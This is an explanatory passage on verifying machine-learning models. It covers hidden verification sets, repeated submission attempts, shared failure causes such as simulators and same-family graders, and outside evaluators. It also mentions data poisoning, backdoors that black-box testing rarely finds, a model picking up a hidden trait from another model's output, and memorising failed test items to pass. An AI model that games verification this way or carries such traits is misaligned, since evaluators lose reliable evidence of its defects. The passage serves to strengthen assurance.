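Unlike the developers, the people who collect the verification data are trying to make the model fail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car using its high beams in fog on a rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Data from normal driving would rarely include such a combination. A verification set full of such cases is good for finding weaknesses, but the model's accuracy on it will probably be lower than in everyday use.

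The developers shouldn't see the verification cases, or they may fix those examples without fixing the general problem. Suppose a model must get at least 95% of 500 verification images right and gets 460, or 92%. The verifiers send the 40 failed images to the developers, who add them to the training data. If the model memorises half of them, it will get 480 right and pass with 96%, although its accuracy on new images may still be 92%.

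Verifiers could instead describe the kind of failure, such as poor detection in bright sunlight. The developers can then collect their own images in sunlight, and the verifiers can test the new model on images that nobody has used before.

Even a bare "fail" gives developers some information, and repeated attempts give a bad model more chances to pass by luck. In the earlier example, a defective model has a 10% chance of passing a sound test. If developers may submit it up to three times, with minor changes that don't remove the defect, and the results are independent, the chance of passing at least once rises to 27%. A model that passes then has a 6.4% chance of being defective, compared with 2.7% if only one attempt is allowed. The process depends on telling developers when a model fails, because a failed verification is supposed to send them back to earlier stages. Verifiers therefore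 need to plan for new data from the start and record how many attempts a model has had.

Hiding the verification data from a language model's developers isn't enough to prevent contamination, because the training data may still include the same material. Statistical detectors often miss this overlap, so verifiers need records of what the model trained on, but developers still shouldn't see the verification data.

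Access to these records also helps with verification and auditing. *Verification of the learned model* says verification should cover the desired properties of earlier stages, including whether the training data were complete. Banerjee and Aarne note that people auditing a model benefit from seeing its training data.

### Shared causes of failure

The probability example assumed that the training check and the test miss defects independently. The check missed 19% of defective models and the sound test missed 10%, so 1.9% of defective models would pass both. A model that passed both would have a 0.6% chance of being defective.

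Suppose instead that the training check also misses every defect that the test misses. Together they would miss 10% of defective models, and a model that passed both would have a 3.0% chance of a defect. This is slightly worse than the 2.7% for the test alone, because the training check would remove some good models but none of the defective ones that get through the test.

A shared data source can cause this kind of overlap. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%). Suppose such a model is right for 92% of men and 70% of women. If the verifiers take their test patients from the same source, the model will score 90.6%, but its accuracy would be 81% in a group of patients that is half women.

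AMLAS doesn't automatically prevent this problem, because all three datasets have to meet the same data requirements. If nobody thought to require a balance of men and women, the training data and the verification data could both pass with the same imbalance. Separate teams would help only if at least one of them questioned the requirements.

Simulators can have the same effect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Reinforcement learning usually has no fixed datasets to divide, so the paper replaces the three datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan written by an independent team. Its running example is a small delivery vehicle that must reach its destination without running out of energy, staying too long in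 unsafe zones or hitting an obstacle.

If the simulator gives the vehicle's wheels too much grip, the model will learn to drive under false conditions, and an independent team that tests it in the same simulator will find nothing wrong. Imrie and colleagues require a simulator to reproduce real-world dynamics, and AMLAS recommends testing the complete system on real hardware wherever possible. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often represent sensor noise poorly.

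Training and testing are also linked when language models from one family write the training examples and grade the test. The tested model may then have learned the style that the grader favours. Banerjee and Aarne describe research in which a model picked up a trait from another model's output, even though the output seemed unrelated to the trait, but only when both models came from the same base model.

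Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work. This should help against an attack on one company. But they overstate the protection when they say it ensures that the other developers' models remain trustworthy if one is compromised, because developers may train on the same poisoned web pages.

Testers can plant defects to measure how often the training check and the test miss the same ones. If the training check misses 19 of 100 planted defects and the test misses 10, about two should escape both when the misses are unrelated. If eight escape both, the checks tend to miss the same defects. The result may not hold for defects that nobody thought to plant.

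### The case for and against outside evaluators

AMLAS recommends that verification engineers be more independent of the developers when the model is more critical. They may need to belong to a different team or even a different organisation. Outsiders bring different assumptions, have less reason to want a high score and can keep the verification data away from the developers. The EU's code of practice also generally calls for outside evaluators.

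Outside evaluations have disadvantages too. Developers usually know a model's weaknesses better than outsiders do, and an evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays may not be very independent. Access is a more serious problem. An outsider who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs is unlikely to find a backdoor. But giving more people access to the weights and training systems creates more opportunities for theft or tampering.

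The earlier example shows the trade-off between independence and access. The developers' own test had a 30% chance of being broken and passed 10% of defective models when it worked, so a model that passed still had a 9.0% chance of being defective. Suppose an outsider's test has only a 10% chance of being broken but, because of limited access, passes 30% of defective models when it works. A model that passes then has a 9.2% chance of being defective, so the limited access cancels the benefit of independence. If the outsider had enough access to pass only 10% of defective models when the test works, that chance would fall to 5.0%.

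What outside assessors are asked to do also matters. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for government, lists external assessors "where applicable" and has them review the evidence the framework produces. Assessors can find gaps and contradictions by reviewing documents, but if they don't run any tests, they have to rely on the developer's logs. Rerunning even a small sample of the tests, with the assessor's own items and harness, would give evidence that doesn't depend on those logs.
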